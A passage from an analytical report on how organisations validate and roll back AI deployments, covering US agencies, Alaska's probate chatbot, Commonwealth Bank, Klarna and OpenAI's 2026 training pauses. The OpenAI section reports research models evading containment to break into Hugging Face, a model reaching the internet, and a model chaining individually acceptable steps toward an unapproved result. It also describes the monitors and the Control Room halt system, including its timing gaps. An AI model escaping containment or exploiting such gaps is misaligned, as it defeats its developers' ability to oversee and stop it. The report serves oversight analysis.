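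VA's process for escalating AI safety concerns was also weak. Its system for reporting medical errors and near misses receives about 180,000 reports a year, and the inspectors found none that mentioned AI. AI-related errors could have gone unnoticed, because the system had no category for AI and VA could not identify which records a chatbot had helped write. The patient-safety office had asked for such a category in 2025 but had not received a decision. It had also tried to work with VA's AI teams, but the patient-safety office's AI lead recalled only one meeting with the office responsible for digital health.

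The inspectors published a warning in January 2026, before finishing their review. VA then gave the patient-safety office a seat on an AI committee and began arranging for staff to report AI-related errors. It plans to finish its rules for clinical use of the chatbots by April 2027, a year after the deadline for high-impact systems.

### Missing security approvals at the Department of Agriculture

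Inspectors at the Department of Agriculture (USDA) also concluded that the department had put speed ahead of controls. A senior official must approve the security of every USDA computer system before it is used. Of 82 AI uses in operation, 73 had no such approval, according to the USDA Office of Inspector General's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026). The inspectors also picked eight uses they thought might be high-impact and found that the department had not performed or documented the required reviews. The department missed the April 2026 deadline and had not updated its policies to cover AI.

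The inspectors blamed a process that "prioritized AI implementation over cybersecurity and governance controls". However, the 82 uses came from the department's 2024 inventory, so they were probably running before the budget office issued M-25-21 in April 2025. The memorandum can't have caused the department to skip approvals for systems already in service. It may have made officials less willing to fix the problem, but the inspectors give no evidence of this. A security approval also doesn't show whether a system's answers are accurate, so even the nine approved uses may not have been validated.

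The department agreed to all four of the inspectors' recommendations, including one to assess the risks of AI systems before allowing them on its network. It expects to be doing this by the end of 2026.

### Elsa, the FDA's AI assistant

On May 8, 2025, FDA Commissioner Marty Makary ordered every center in the agency to start deploying generative AI immediately and to finish integrating it by June 30. The FDA described this as an "aggressive timeline" that followed a successful pilot with scientific reviewers (FDA, 2025). One official said some review tasks that had taken three days took minutes with the technology. The announcement did not include the AI's error rate.

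Makary argued that after years of talk about AI, "we cannot afford to keep talking". Robert Califf, who had led the agency twice before, said in NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’* that a regulator faces a "substantial liability" if it fails to use the best technology and methods. He also warned that badly managed contact with the outside world could create conflicts of interest.

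Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *FDA launches agency-wide AI tool ‘Elsa’ ahead of schedule* that the assistant, called Elsa, launched on June 2, 28 days before the deadline. The deadline did not force the agency to cut testing short. It could have used the remaining time to ask Elsa for studies on familiar drugs and look up each one.

Two days later, some employees said Elsa was accurate and helpful, while others said it could give wrong answers, according to *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025). Of six current and former employees who spoke to CNN in July, three had found Elsa useful for tasks such as meeting notes and summaries, and three said it invented studies, according to Gizmodo's *FDA's New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies*. One told CNN, "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable." Elsa also could not open many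 of the documents reviewers needed, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Your Health Today* (2025).

Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* reports that Makary replied that he had not heard "those specific concerns" and that using Elsa was voluntary, as was the training. He may well have been telling the truth, but a trade publication had reported wrong answers seven weeks earlier, and the details should have reached him by then if the agency had a working way to escalate problems. The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system that staff say frequently invents* reports that the agency's head of AI, Jeremy Walsh, acknowledged the problem and compared Elsa to other large language models.

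Making Elsa optional was a real safeguard. Makary's deadline applied to the agency's centers and no employee had a quota, so staff had no reason to pad their use, and those who distrusted Elsa could ignore it. But optional use doesn't protect the public from a reviewer who trusts Elsa too much. Makary also told CNN that most employees used it to organize work, which included finding studies, a task in which an invented study could do harm.

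The evidence of harm is thin. It comes from a few anonymous employees, whose accounts include no example of an invented study affecting a drug or device decision.

Careful checking also need not use up all the time Elsa saves. Suppose Elsa reduces a three-day task to 15 minutes and its report cites 40 studies. If a reviewer needs ten minutes to look up each study and confirm what it found, checking takes under seven hours and still leaves a saving of about two days. The risk is that managers will allow only 15 minutes for the whole task. The FDA also had fewer people to do the checking after its parent department dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025, though the department began rehiring some of them in May (Athni, 2026, *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*).

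The FDA still uses Elsa and has expanded its role. On May 6, 2026, the agency released version 4.0, which it says is available to all staff, and merged more than 40 data sources into a platform called HALO. MeriTalk's *FDA Rolls Out Latest Version of Elsa AI and a Data Platform* reports that employees can now ask Elsa about the agency's records without uploading them first. This should help with the complaint about missing documents and may reduce invented studies, since Elsa can draw on real text. It could still misread that text, as legal research tools sometimes do. Athni warns that a retrieval error could now spread through a whole review, and that reviewers who rarely read the original evidence may become worse at noticing mistakes.

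The agency has also switched Elsa's underlying model from Anthropic's Claude to Google's Gemini, so what employees had learned about where it fails may no longer apply. M-25-21 requires a new assessment of a high-impact system after a significant modification. Elsa could fall outside that rule if the agency considers its reviewers' judgment, rather than Elsa's output, the principal basis for their decisions.

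### The Defense Department's January 2026 strategy

The Defense Department has a stronger argument for speed than most agencies because its adversaries are also investing heavily in AI. If it adopts a tool late, it may face an enemy that already has it, whereas a regulator would lose only the tool's benefits during the delay. In January 2026 the Secretary of Defense issued an AI strategy that set new timelines for development and called for an "AI first" fighting force on a wartime footing. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review, describes the strategy and the safeguards that remain.

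The strategy directs the department to measure how new AI affects its missions, which is a better goal than counting users. It also calls for models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Some AI companies restrict what customers may do with their models. Without these outside limits, the department has to rely more on its own controls.

On paper, those controls still existed in January 2026. The department's guidance made its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office responsible for policy on safe and ethical AI, and the military services and defense agencies had to carry it out. A division of that office had to build trust through "rigorous assessment, test and evaluation, and monitoring", but it also had to speed up adoption and streamline rules that stood in the way. Chief AI officers in civilian agencies faced a similar conflict.

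The department's 2022 plan offers a way to reconcile the two tasks by arguing that testing speeds up adoption, because troops hesitate to use a system they do not trust. This is plausible for a tool such as Maven, which detects objects in images and video so that analysts can find them quickly. If Maven were often wrong, analysts would have to recheck everything and save little time. The argument is weaker when a system makes rare but serious mistakes, because automation bias can set in before anyone encounters one.

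GAO found that the office struggled to coordinate this work and find enough people to do it. GAO recommended that the office define roles in the group that resolves problems with responsible AI and decide how often the group should meet. The office used to report directly to the deputy secretary, but in August 2025 the department placed it under the undersecretary for research and engineering, which adds a step for anyone trying to escalate a concern.

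The Defense Department's record is much less public than VA's. M-25-21 does not cover AI that is part of a national security system, and the department does not have to publish an inventory of its individual AI uses. It reported 378 uses in February 2026, but no public list shows which ones it has tested or withdrawn.

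## Organizations that delayed or reversed an AI deployment

Federal agencies published little about how they decided to retire AI systems. Delays and reversals at three other organizations are better documented. Alaska's courts kept a chatbot in testing for at least a year longer than planned. Commonwealth Bank of Australia cancelled job cuts it had tied to an AI phone system. The payments company Klarna resumed hiring people for customer service after an AI assistant had taken over most of its chats.

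### Alaska's probate assistant

The Alaska Court System wanted a chatbot that could guide people through probate, the court process for passing on a dead person's property. People without a lawyer often need help with the forms, and the chatbot was meant to help them as court staff do. LawDroid, a legal technology company, built the chatbot, called the Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA). The National Center for State Courts, a nonprofit that advises courts, provided a grant to start the work.

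The team building AVA, the Alaska court system's chatbot, planned to finish in three months. Aubrie Souza, a consultant at the National Center, said in NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn't go smoothly* (2026) that the project had taken "well over a year and three months" by the start of 2026. She attributed the whole delay to the care needed to get it right. In February 2025, *Chatbots for justice* (Runyon, 2025) described AVA as being in its final testing phase. The court released it in January 2026, according to the podcast Court Leader's Advantage (2026), so the final phase lasted about 11 months.

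Stacey Marz, the court system's administrative director, helped lead the project. She normally tells her staff to launch a basic version of a new technology and improve it as they learn, which is similar to Mayor Adams's defense of New York City's chatbot. She made an exception for AVA because acting on a wrong or incomplete answer about an estate could seriously harm people. "We need to be 100% accurate," she told NBC News, adding that this was very difficult with the technology.

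The people who found AVA's errors therefore worked with someone senior enough to delay the launch. No published account describes a formal decision to do so, and the team seems to have kept testing. There is no sign that anyone faced a penalty for missing the three-month schedule.

### How the Alaska team tested its chatbot

The team wrote 91 questions that people might ask about probate. The posted list, *AVA Test Questions* (2026), has 89, two of which repeat earlier ones word for word. Most are ordinary questions, such as what type of case to open or what to do if the will is missing. Some are specific to Alaska, including several about fishing permits and about stock in Alaska Native corporations.

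The list also includes two kinds of question that a less careful tester might leave out. Several ask nearly the same thing in different words, such as how to sell "my mom's house" and "my dead mom's house", and can expose the sort of inconsistency that auditors found in New York City's chatbot. Others have little or nothing to do with probate, such as "My husband hits me" and a request for AVA to act as the user's lawyer. A good answer to these would send the person to the right kind of help, and a chatbot that tried to answer from its probate pages could do harm.

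Team members asked AVA each question, recorded the answer, and judged how accurate and clear it was. LawDroid then adjusted the system, and the team tested it again. The court has not published a scoring scale, a pass mark or the results.

The tests found serious errors. When a tester asked where to get legal help, AVA suggested the alumni network of a law school in Alaska, which has no law school. Souza said the team had trouble with invented answers whichever language model it used, even though AVA was supposed to draw only on the court's own material. Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI as a Gateway to Justice* reports that AVA also inferred incorrect legal principles. That is probably more dangerous than inventing a law school, because people can easily discover that a school doesn't exist but might not notice that a plausible rule about paying an estate's debts is false until the money is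 gone.

To reduce these errors, the team turned the court's guidance into question-and-answer pairs and had every reference checked for legal accuracy. It also removed AVA's condolences after test users said they were tired of hearing that people were sorry for their loss.

Running all 91 questions took too long because a person had to review every answer. The team cut the list to 16, including some that AVA had got wrong, some complicated ones and some basic ones. AVA's suppliers regularly replace the models it depends on, and the new list is short enough for staff to repeat after every change.

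As a measure of accuracy, however, 16 questions are too few. Suppose AVA answered n randomly chosen questions and got them all right. The highest error rate e that would still be reasonably consistent with this result, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, is given by

(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05

If AVA answered all 91 questions correctly, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3 percent. With 16 questions, it could be as high as about 17 percent, or one wrong answer in six. The real list was not random, and the team had adjusted AVA using some of the same questions, so a perfect score would be even weaker evidence of how it handles new ones. The *AVA Test Questions* short list also leaves out the questions about domestic violence and legal representation, so testers using it would not notice if a new model began to answer those badly.

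### What Alaska launched

Complete accuracy was probably out of reach. According to the Cyberjustice Laboratory, Beagle+, a similar legal chatbot in British Columbia, was 70 percent accurate in early trials and 90 percent accurate with a better model. Even after its developers improved how it searched for information and had legal experts review its answers, it reached 99 percent.

Marz responded by narrowing AVA's purpose. The court had wanted AVA to replicate the help staff give at its self-help center, but she told NBC News that "we're not confident that the bots can work in that fashion". AVA covers only probate in Alaska. It does not give legal advice or review documents, and each answer links to the court web pages it is based on, according to the Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)*.

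The same page carries a warning that AVA may make mistakes and that users should check its answers against the linked pages. *When courts meet GenAI* (Butler, 2026) reports that the team kept this kind of warning even after careful testing. Like New York City's disclaimer, the warning makes the chatbot less useful to anyone who follows it, but AVA provides the page to check each time.

The delay meant that, for an extra year, Alaskans who needed help with probate at night or on a weekend had no AI assistant to ask. The court kept its web pages and staff, so the delay did not take away any help people already had.

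There is no public figure for AVA's accuracy since the launch. The court keeps transcripts of the conversations and says it may have outside organizations audit them and publish a report. Without such a report, nobody outside the court can tell whether the extra year made AVA reliable or only removed the errors the team found with its own questions.

### Commonwealth Bank's cancelled job cuts

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest lender, announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot, an AI system that answers phone calls. The bank said automating simple queries made it easier and faster for customers to get help, according to Cyber Daily's *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash* (2025). The bank also said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to a Finance Sector Union statement summarized in Bloomberg's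 *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*.

The union's members said instead that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*. A union has an interest in opposing job cuts, but overtime leaves payroll records, so inventing this claim shortly before a tribunal hearing would have been risky.

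Both accounts of the calls could be true. If the bot handled 2,000 calls a week that staff would otherwise have answered, but customers made 3,000 more calls a week than before, staff would have had 1,000 extra calls to answer. Their calls would probably also have taken longer on average, because the bot had removed the simple ones. The bank could have measured the bot's performance accurately and still misjudged how many people it needed.

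Even if calls did fall by 2,000 a week, that would hardly account for 45 full-time jobs. If each call takes ten minutes, 2,000 calls take about 333 hours. A full-time employee in Australia normally works 38 hours a week, and might spend 60 percent of that time, or 23 hours, talking to customers. On those assumptions, the bot would have saved the work of about 15 people. The average call would have had to last about half an hour for the bot to save the work of 45. Some of the 45 may have worked part-time, and the bank may have expected calls to fall further, but it has not published a calculation.

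The union said that the bank repeatedly refused to be open about call volumes, and in August it took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's national workplace tribunal. Under Australian law, a redundancy is genuine only if the employer no longer needs anyone to do the job, so the bank would have had to defend its estimate of the workload. The bank reversed the cuts by August 21, before the commission had ruled and with another hearing due the following week.

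CBA told HRD that its first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant (*CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*). It apologized and said it should have been more thorough. The bank did not tell HRD what caused the error, but it acknowledged to the Australian Financial Review that workloads had increased, according to *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025). It also began a review of its internal processes, The Market Online reported.

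The bank must have had much of the relevant information before the union went to the tribunal. If the union's account is right, some managers were approving overtime in the same weeks that others were declaring the jobs unnecessary. Either the people planning the cuts never learned about the overtime, or they knew and went ahead. Either way, escalation inside the bank failed, and employees succeeded only by going to an outside body that the bank could not ignore.

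The bank reversed its decision on the 45 jobs less than two months after announcing it, and could offer the workers their existing jobs, a different job at the bank or a payment to leave. Julia Angrisano, the union's national secretary, said in The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs* that the workers had endured weeks of stress over whether they could pay their bills. The bank's admission covered only those 45 jobs, half of the 90 cuts it had announced, according to Broker Daily's *CBA backs down on AI-induced job cuts* (2025).

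Nothing in the bank's statement suggests that it withdrew the voice bot, and it may have had no reason to, since a bot can handle simple calls well without replacing 45 people. The bank skipped validating its staffing estimate, which it could have done by keeping the jobs for a few months and counting the calls that still reached staff.

No public record shows a target or deadline for the voice bot, so the case provides little evidence about adoption mandates. But it shows how an unverified claim about AI can lead to a decision that is harder to reverse than the software deployment.

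### Klarna's return to hiring people

In February 2024, Klarna, a Swedish company best known for loans that let shoppers pay later, announced the first month's results from an AI assistant it had built with OpenAI. The assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer-service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers resolved their problems in under two minutes, compared with 11 before, and repeat inquiries fell by 25 percent. Klarna said customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, and it expected the assistant to add $40 million to profits that year.

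The chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, was one of the best-known advocates of replacing office work with AI and had largely stopped hiring. The case therefore meets at least the middle of the three grades of evidence, which is documented pressure to use AI.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost in organizing customer service, and that the result was "lower quality". Klarna began a pilot program to recruit customer service agents who would work remotely and choose their own hours. He wanted customers to know they could always reach a person.

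Those remarks and the satisfaction figures from 2024 can both be accurate, because an average can hide failures in the chats that matter most. If nine in ten customers ask a simple question about a refund or a payment date, the assistant can match human agents on average while failing many of the customers with a disputed charge. Repeat inquiries can also fall because customers have given up, rather than because their problems were solved. Klarna's early figures described speed and volume in detail, but none measured how well the assistant handled difficult cases.

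Klarna kept its AI assistant and gave it more work overall, while adding people for customers who needed them. In November 2025, Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents, up from 700, and had saved the company about $60 million. Headlines correctly reported that Klarna was adding people, but some wrongly described it as abandoning AI.

Klarna could change course partly because it had never closed its human customer service. If the AI assistant handled two-thirds of the chats in its first month, people still handled more than a million. Klarna also outsourced much of that work to firms that can move trained agents between clients. A company that had employed all its own agents and dismissed them would have had to recruit new ones.

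### Why rollback becomes harder once staff have left

The three organizations reacted to different signals and had different things to go back to.

| | Alaska Court System | Commonwealth Bank | Klarna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Wrong answers in staff tests | Reports of rising workloads, then a tribunal case | Chief executive's judgment that quality had fallen |
| Time taken | More than 15 months to launch, instead of three | Less than two months from announcement to reversal | About 15 months from first results to renewed hiring |
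| Earlier way of working | Staff and web pages still in place | The 45 people still had their jobs | People still handled some of the chats |
| AI system afterward | Launched with narrower aims | No sign of withdrawal | Stayed in use and took on more work |

An organization can switch off an AI system quickly, but it then needs people to take the work back. Suppose a call center uses AI to replace 45 agents who each take 40 calls a day (these figures are invented). If the agents are still employed when the system fails, they can resume answering those 1,800 daily calls the next morning. If they have left, and recruiting and training replacements takes 12 weeks, about 108,000 calls will go to overworked colleagues or go unanswered in the meantime.

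New hires don't fully replace the old staff either. An experienced agent knows which written rules have exceptions and which department can fix an unusual problem, and may never have written this down. People who move to other duties also lose practice, so an organization can lose some capacity without dismissing anyone.

When staff leave, managers are also less likely to hear about problems. The employees who work alongside a new system are often the first to notice its mistakes, and they are also the ones it is meant to replace. The bank's agents knew that calls were increasing because they were answering them. If the bank had cut their jobs and the remaining staff had been too busy or too worried to speak up, the main evidence would have been longer waits for customers, which managers could have attributed to other causes.

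Staff cuts also make a reversal harder to fund. Before the cuts, a manager who keeps the old staff is spending money that the organization has already approved. Afterward, next year's plan includes the savings, so the manager has to request new money and admit that the savings weren't real. Even when an organization keeps its old way of working, someone still has to be willing to order the rollback. New York City had none of these problems with its business chatbot, since its older services were still running, but it took almost two years to withdraw the chatbot.

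Keeping all 45 agents through an eight-week trial is also expensive. The call center in the example would pay for 360 weeks of work, some of which it might not need. That expense is reasonable if a failed system would leave customers without access to their money, but perhaps not if it would delay answers about opening hours. An organization can lower the cost by reducing staff only as people leave voluntarily, or by moving agents to other work while keeping the right to call them back.

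### Why successful prevention rarely becomes news

AVA's errors reached testers rather than grieving families, but most coverage treated the project as a failure. NBC News wrote of "false starts and false answers". Landymore's *Court System Says Hallucinating AI System Is Ready to Be Deployed* called the chatbot "a hallucinating disaster". The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, includes the NBC News article, although NBC published it before AVA opened to the public.

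The National Center for State Courts (NCSC), which helped pay for AVA, attributed the same 15 months to a "deliberate, standards-driven approach". NCSC has an interest in presenting the delay that way, and the project may also have taken five times as long as planned because the team underestimated the work. Still, a court administrator who read the coverage could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to disclose failed tests.

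Most organizations that delay or reverse an AI deployment say nothing publicly. If a company tests a chatbot, finds that it makes up refund rules and cancels it, no customer has been harmed and the company has no reason to issue a press release. The three cases here became public for unusual reasons: a court spoke openly to a reporter, a union had a grievance, and a chief executive had advertised the original decision.

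It is impossible to estimate from public cases how often controls work, because nobody knows what share of caught and escaped faults the press reports. Suppose 100 organizations each have a system with a serious fault, and their controls catch 80 of the faults before launch. If the press reports one in 20 of the caught faults and half of those that escape, the public will hear of 4 successes and 10 failures. Controls will appear to work 29 percent of the time instead of 80 percent. If the press reported caught faults even less often, the apparent rate could be 10 percent or lower.

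Better estimates would require private records of what organizations tested, delayed and cancelled. Few organizations have a reason to publish those records. OpenAI was unusual in announcing pauses in its own work in 2026.

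## OpenAI's pauses and release reviews in 2026

OpenAI paused work on models that its customers did not yet have. An AI developer runs a model on its own computers during training and then gives it to its staff, so the model can do damage before anyone outside the company uses it. At this stage, validation means testing a model before employees rely on it, and rollback means stopping a training run or taking a model away from staff.

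### The two pauses

During a test in July 2026, OpenAI research models got around their containment controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided job by job which could safely resume, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

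OpenAI's second reason for caution was that Astra, an upcoming model, might have "critical" cyber capabilities. The company said on August 7 that it could not rule this out (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its main safety rules, a model at that level needs strong safeguards during development, even if the company never plans to release it. On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached that level, the first of its models to do so (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*).

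On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In this training, a model attempts many tasks and is rewarded for its better attempts. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

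OpenAI paused a second time a month later, when a research model gained limited internet access on September 20. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1. In August, OpenAI had said it was designing its new network controls so that no single failure would allow internet access. But it was still moving research jobs to the new environments at that time, so it is unclear whether the new controls failed or had not yet been applied to this job. OpenAI has since added blocks at two independent levels.

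OpenAI noticed the September event much sooner than the July one. In September, its monitoring system flagged the behavior within 15 minutes. The July intrusion apparently took place several days before OpenAI knew of it, according to a letter from members of the U.S. House of Representatives. The comparison is rough because the two events were very different in scale, but OpenAI had also changed its monitoring, which before the summer did not cover every job in which a model used tools.

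These precautions are expensive. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models, and says the new security standards caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Experts told Fortune that the computing for the July investigation alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Still, a company can resume a paused training run more easily than it can restart a call center whose staff have left, because it still has the computers and researchers.

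### Pressure to build quickly

No usage target or commercial deadline appears in OpenAI's accounts of the pauses or in the press reports on them. The documented pressure is to develop more capable models quickly, not to get more people to use them. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, told reporters in August of "an incredible feeling of urgency" to advance the field and to prepare for similar progress elsewhere. The case therefore ranks no higher than the middle of the three grades of evidence.

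Competition could have a similar effect to a launch deadline. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that four days before OpenAI announced its August pause, its rival Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. A company that stops while its competitors continue may lose customers and researchers to them. OpenAI paused anyway, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". Alignment is the work of making a model behave as its developers intend.

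Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, said the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "responsibly scale at maximum speed" (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

### Reviews before staff and customers get a model

OpenAI now divides a model's life cycle into three stages, research, staff use and release. A model must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next, and the reviewers assess both the model and its safeguards. OpenAI set out this process on November 18 in *Managing frontier AI risk*, and the fullest press account is 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

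| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment, with no internet connection during training | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | The internet, employees' Slack messages, OpenAI's source code and internal systems | Alignment, automatic filters and monitoring |
| Release | Whatever customers connect it to | Alignment, automatic filters and investigation of suspicious use |

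The risk rises most abruptly when a model moves from research to staff use, because it leaves its isolated environment and gains access to the company's own code. Before that move, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions. It also replays records of past work in Codex, its coding agent, to see how the new model behaves on the same tasks. This is a good way to validate a model because the tasks are realistic and nobody depends on the results. However, once the new model does something the old one did not, the rest of the record may no longer match the new situation.

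In July, OpenAI reported that it had paused staff use of a new model after the model took a series of steps that each looked acceptable but led to a result nobody would have approved. OpenAI then rebuilt the safeguards to examine whole sequences of actions and turned the incidents into tests for later models. These tests will catch repeats of old failures more reliably than new kinds of failure.

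Staff use also serves as a test for the public release, because OpenAI examines the alerts from employees' normal work with the model before deciding whether to release it. New York City left the public to find its chatbot's errors, but OpenAI's process suggests an intermediate step in which employees encounter unexpected failures first. This is risky because these employees work with some of the company's most sensitive systems.

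Under the 2025 version of the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group made recommendations, OpenAI's leaders approved or rejected them, and a board committee oversaw the leaders' decisions. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, but the advisory group and the board committee still had oversight roles in November. Under the 2025 rules, at least, leaders who wanted to release a model could overrule advisers who wanted to delay it. Chief AI officers in US agencies face a milder version of this conflict.

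OpenAI also dissolved its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. Miranda (2026) reported this in *OpenAI disuelve al equipo que evaluaba los riesgos catastróficos de su IA* the day before the company announced its August pause. OpenAI may have given that work to other teams. A separate team can object to a launch more easily, but a team inside the research group may see problems earlier.

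OpenAI cancelled the launch of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October, according to *Sam Altman defiende aceptar riesgos de la IA* (Luis A., 2026). If a safety review led to the cancellation, this would be the best evidence so far that the reviews can stop a release.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety cases are used in aviation and nuclear power. They shift the burden of proof to the people who want to proceed, who have to show why the system is safe and can't rely only on a lack of reported problems.

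OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, called for structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents. But OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and was still writing the framework that would turn its guidelines into rules. It also acknowledged that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation, because each more capable generation of models can behave in new ways that an earlier model's safety case may not cover.

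### Halting a job within 35 seconds

On November 9 OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. Previously, stopping a job could depend on how its program was written. The new system cuts off the model's output, which every kind of job needs, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) describes how a monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model under training and, if it finds a serious problem, sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the system checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. OpenAI says that cutting off access takes at most 35 seconds, because the system briefly stores earlier permissions, and that it is working to remove the delay. If Control Room fails, all frontier research jobs lose access to their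 models until it is working again.

Thirty-five seconds is a short time for one model, but a large group can do a lot of work in it. OpenAI used 10,000 agents on a single mathematics problem this year, and that many agents do about 97 hours of combined work in 35 seconds.

In September, however, most of the delay came before the job stopped. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes after the monitoring system raised it, but OpenAI did not halt the job for about two and a half hours. Under its August rules, staff were supposed to pause a job if they could not show within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert was false. Perhaps the alert had a lower priority, staff were slow to agree on what it meant, or the job was hard to stop. A 35-second halt would have helped only if the job was hard to stop.

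OpenAI now stops a job automatically when its monitoring system detects that a model has reached the internet. With September's detection time, an automatic stop would have ended the job in under 16 minutes. But a false alarm now interrupts research without anyone checking it first, and researchers who lose work this way may press for a less sensitive monitor.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule is notable because it covers what staff should do when they are unsure. If they have doubts about a serious alert, the job is supposed to stop. New York, by contrast, left its chatbot running despite doubts about its answers.

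### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Automatic monitoring can detect what a model does, but someone still has to object if managers restart a run too early or release a model that isn't ready. On September 16, OpenAI gave all employees a formal way to refer suspected misbehavior by models to its safety and alignment teams. The company aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, while complex cases take longer. Fried and Sabin report that employees can go to senior leaders if reviewers overrule them.

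About two weeks later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three had worked on the kind of controls the company was promoting. Wang had co-led the work on safety cases, and Balesni had studied how to test models for misalignment. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an independent nonprofit that investigated the July incident.

Korbak said the company told him he was fired over how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR had been his job. Balesni said he believed OpenAI had fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute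 over AI risks* (2026). The company did not specify what they had done.

An AI company has good reasons to enforce such policies. Details of a security weakness could help an attacker, and an outside investigator does not need to see everything. The researchers say Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Outsiders cannot judge whether the dismissals were justified without knowing what the researchers shared and which rule it broke.

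In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni were mainly concerned about the colleagues they had left behind. They wrote that staff had been able to raise safety concerns and disagree openly, but that OpenAI's handling of the dismissals had made people afraid to do so. They said that if behavior considered normal a month earlier was now a reason for dismissal, employees would be "left guessing where the line is".

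This could happen even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them. An employee who sees three safety researchers leave suddenly, and doesn't know what they did wrong, may decide it is safest to share less with everyone. The company could reduce that risk without discussing the three dismissals by publishing clear examples of what staff may tell an outside evaluator.

The evidence that people have become afraid comes from the three researchers, who have an interest in the dispute but also know many of the employees. OpenAI could check by comparing how many cases employees reported before and after the dismissals. A fall alone would be hard to interpret, since models might have misbehaved less. A fall would be more worrying if the monitoring system kept finding as many problems as before.

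### Outside checks on OpenAI's controls

Most evidence that OpenAI's new controls work comes from OpenAI. It uses its own strongest models to look for weaknesses in its containment, and the 35-second limit is its own figure. METR and Redwood Research published independent reports on the July incident, but these cover what went wrong before OpenAI announced most of the new controls. Outside testers also examine the most capable models before release, but this does not test whether OpenAI can stop a model during training.

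ABC News reports that OpenAI has promised to allow outside safety monitors into the company, and that the three dismissed researchers urged it to keep that promise. Such monitors would be more useful if they could publish findings that OpenAI disputed, as New York's comptroller did with the city's chatbot.

Some redaction would be reasonable, especially while a security weakness remained unfixed. But readers can't tell whether a missing passage would have changed the conclusion, and a delayed report may appear after OpenAI has already released the model. If the outside monitors stated how many passages OpenAI had removed, and whether they still stood by the conclusions without them, readers could better judge how much to trust the result. The monitors' access may matter more than redaction, because they can't report on a system they haven't examined.

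Outside monitors would also depend on employees to tell them where to look. Since Korbak says he lost his job over his contact with METR, others may hesitate to volunteer information even when company rules allow it. Monitors who could inspect records and run tests themselves would rely less on employees.

They could test Control Room quite cheaply by ordering halts at random times, on jobs they chose themselves, and measuring how long each took. If 59 halts in a row finished within 35 seconds, they could be reasonably confident that at least 95 percent of halts on similar jobs would do so. They would also need to switch Control Room off and confirm that the models stopped. The results would reveal little that OpenAI needs to keep secret.

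## What surveys show about corporate AI governance

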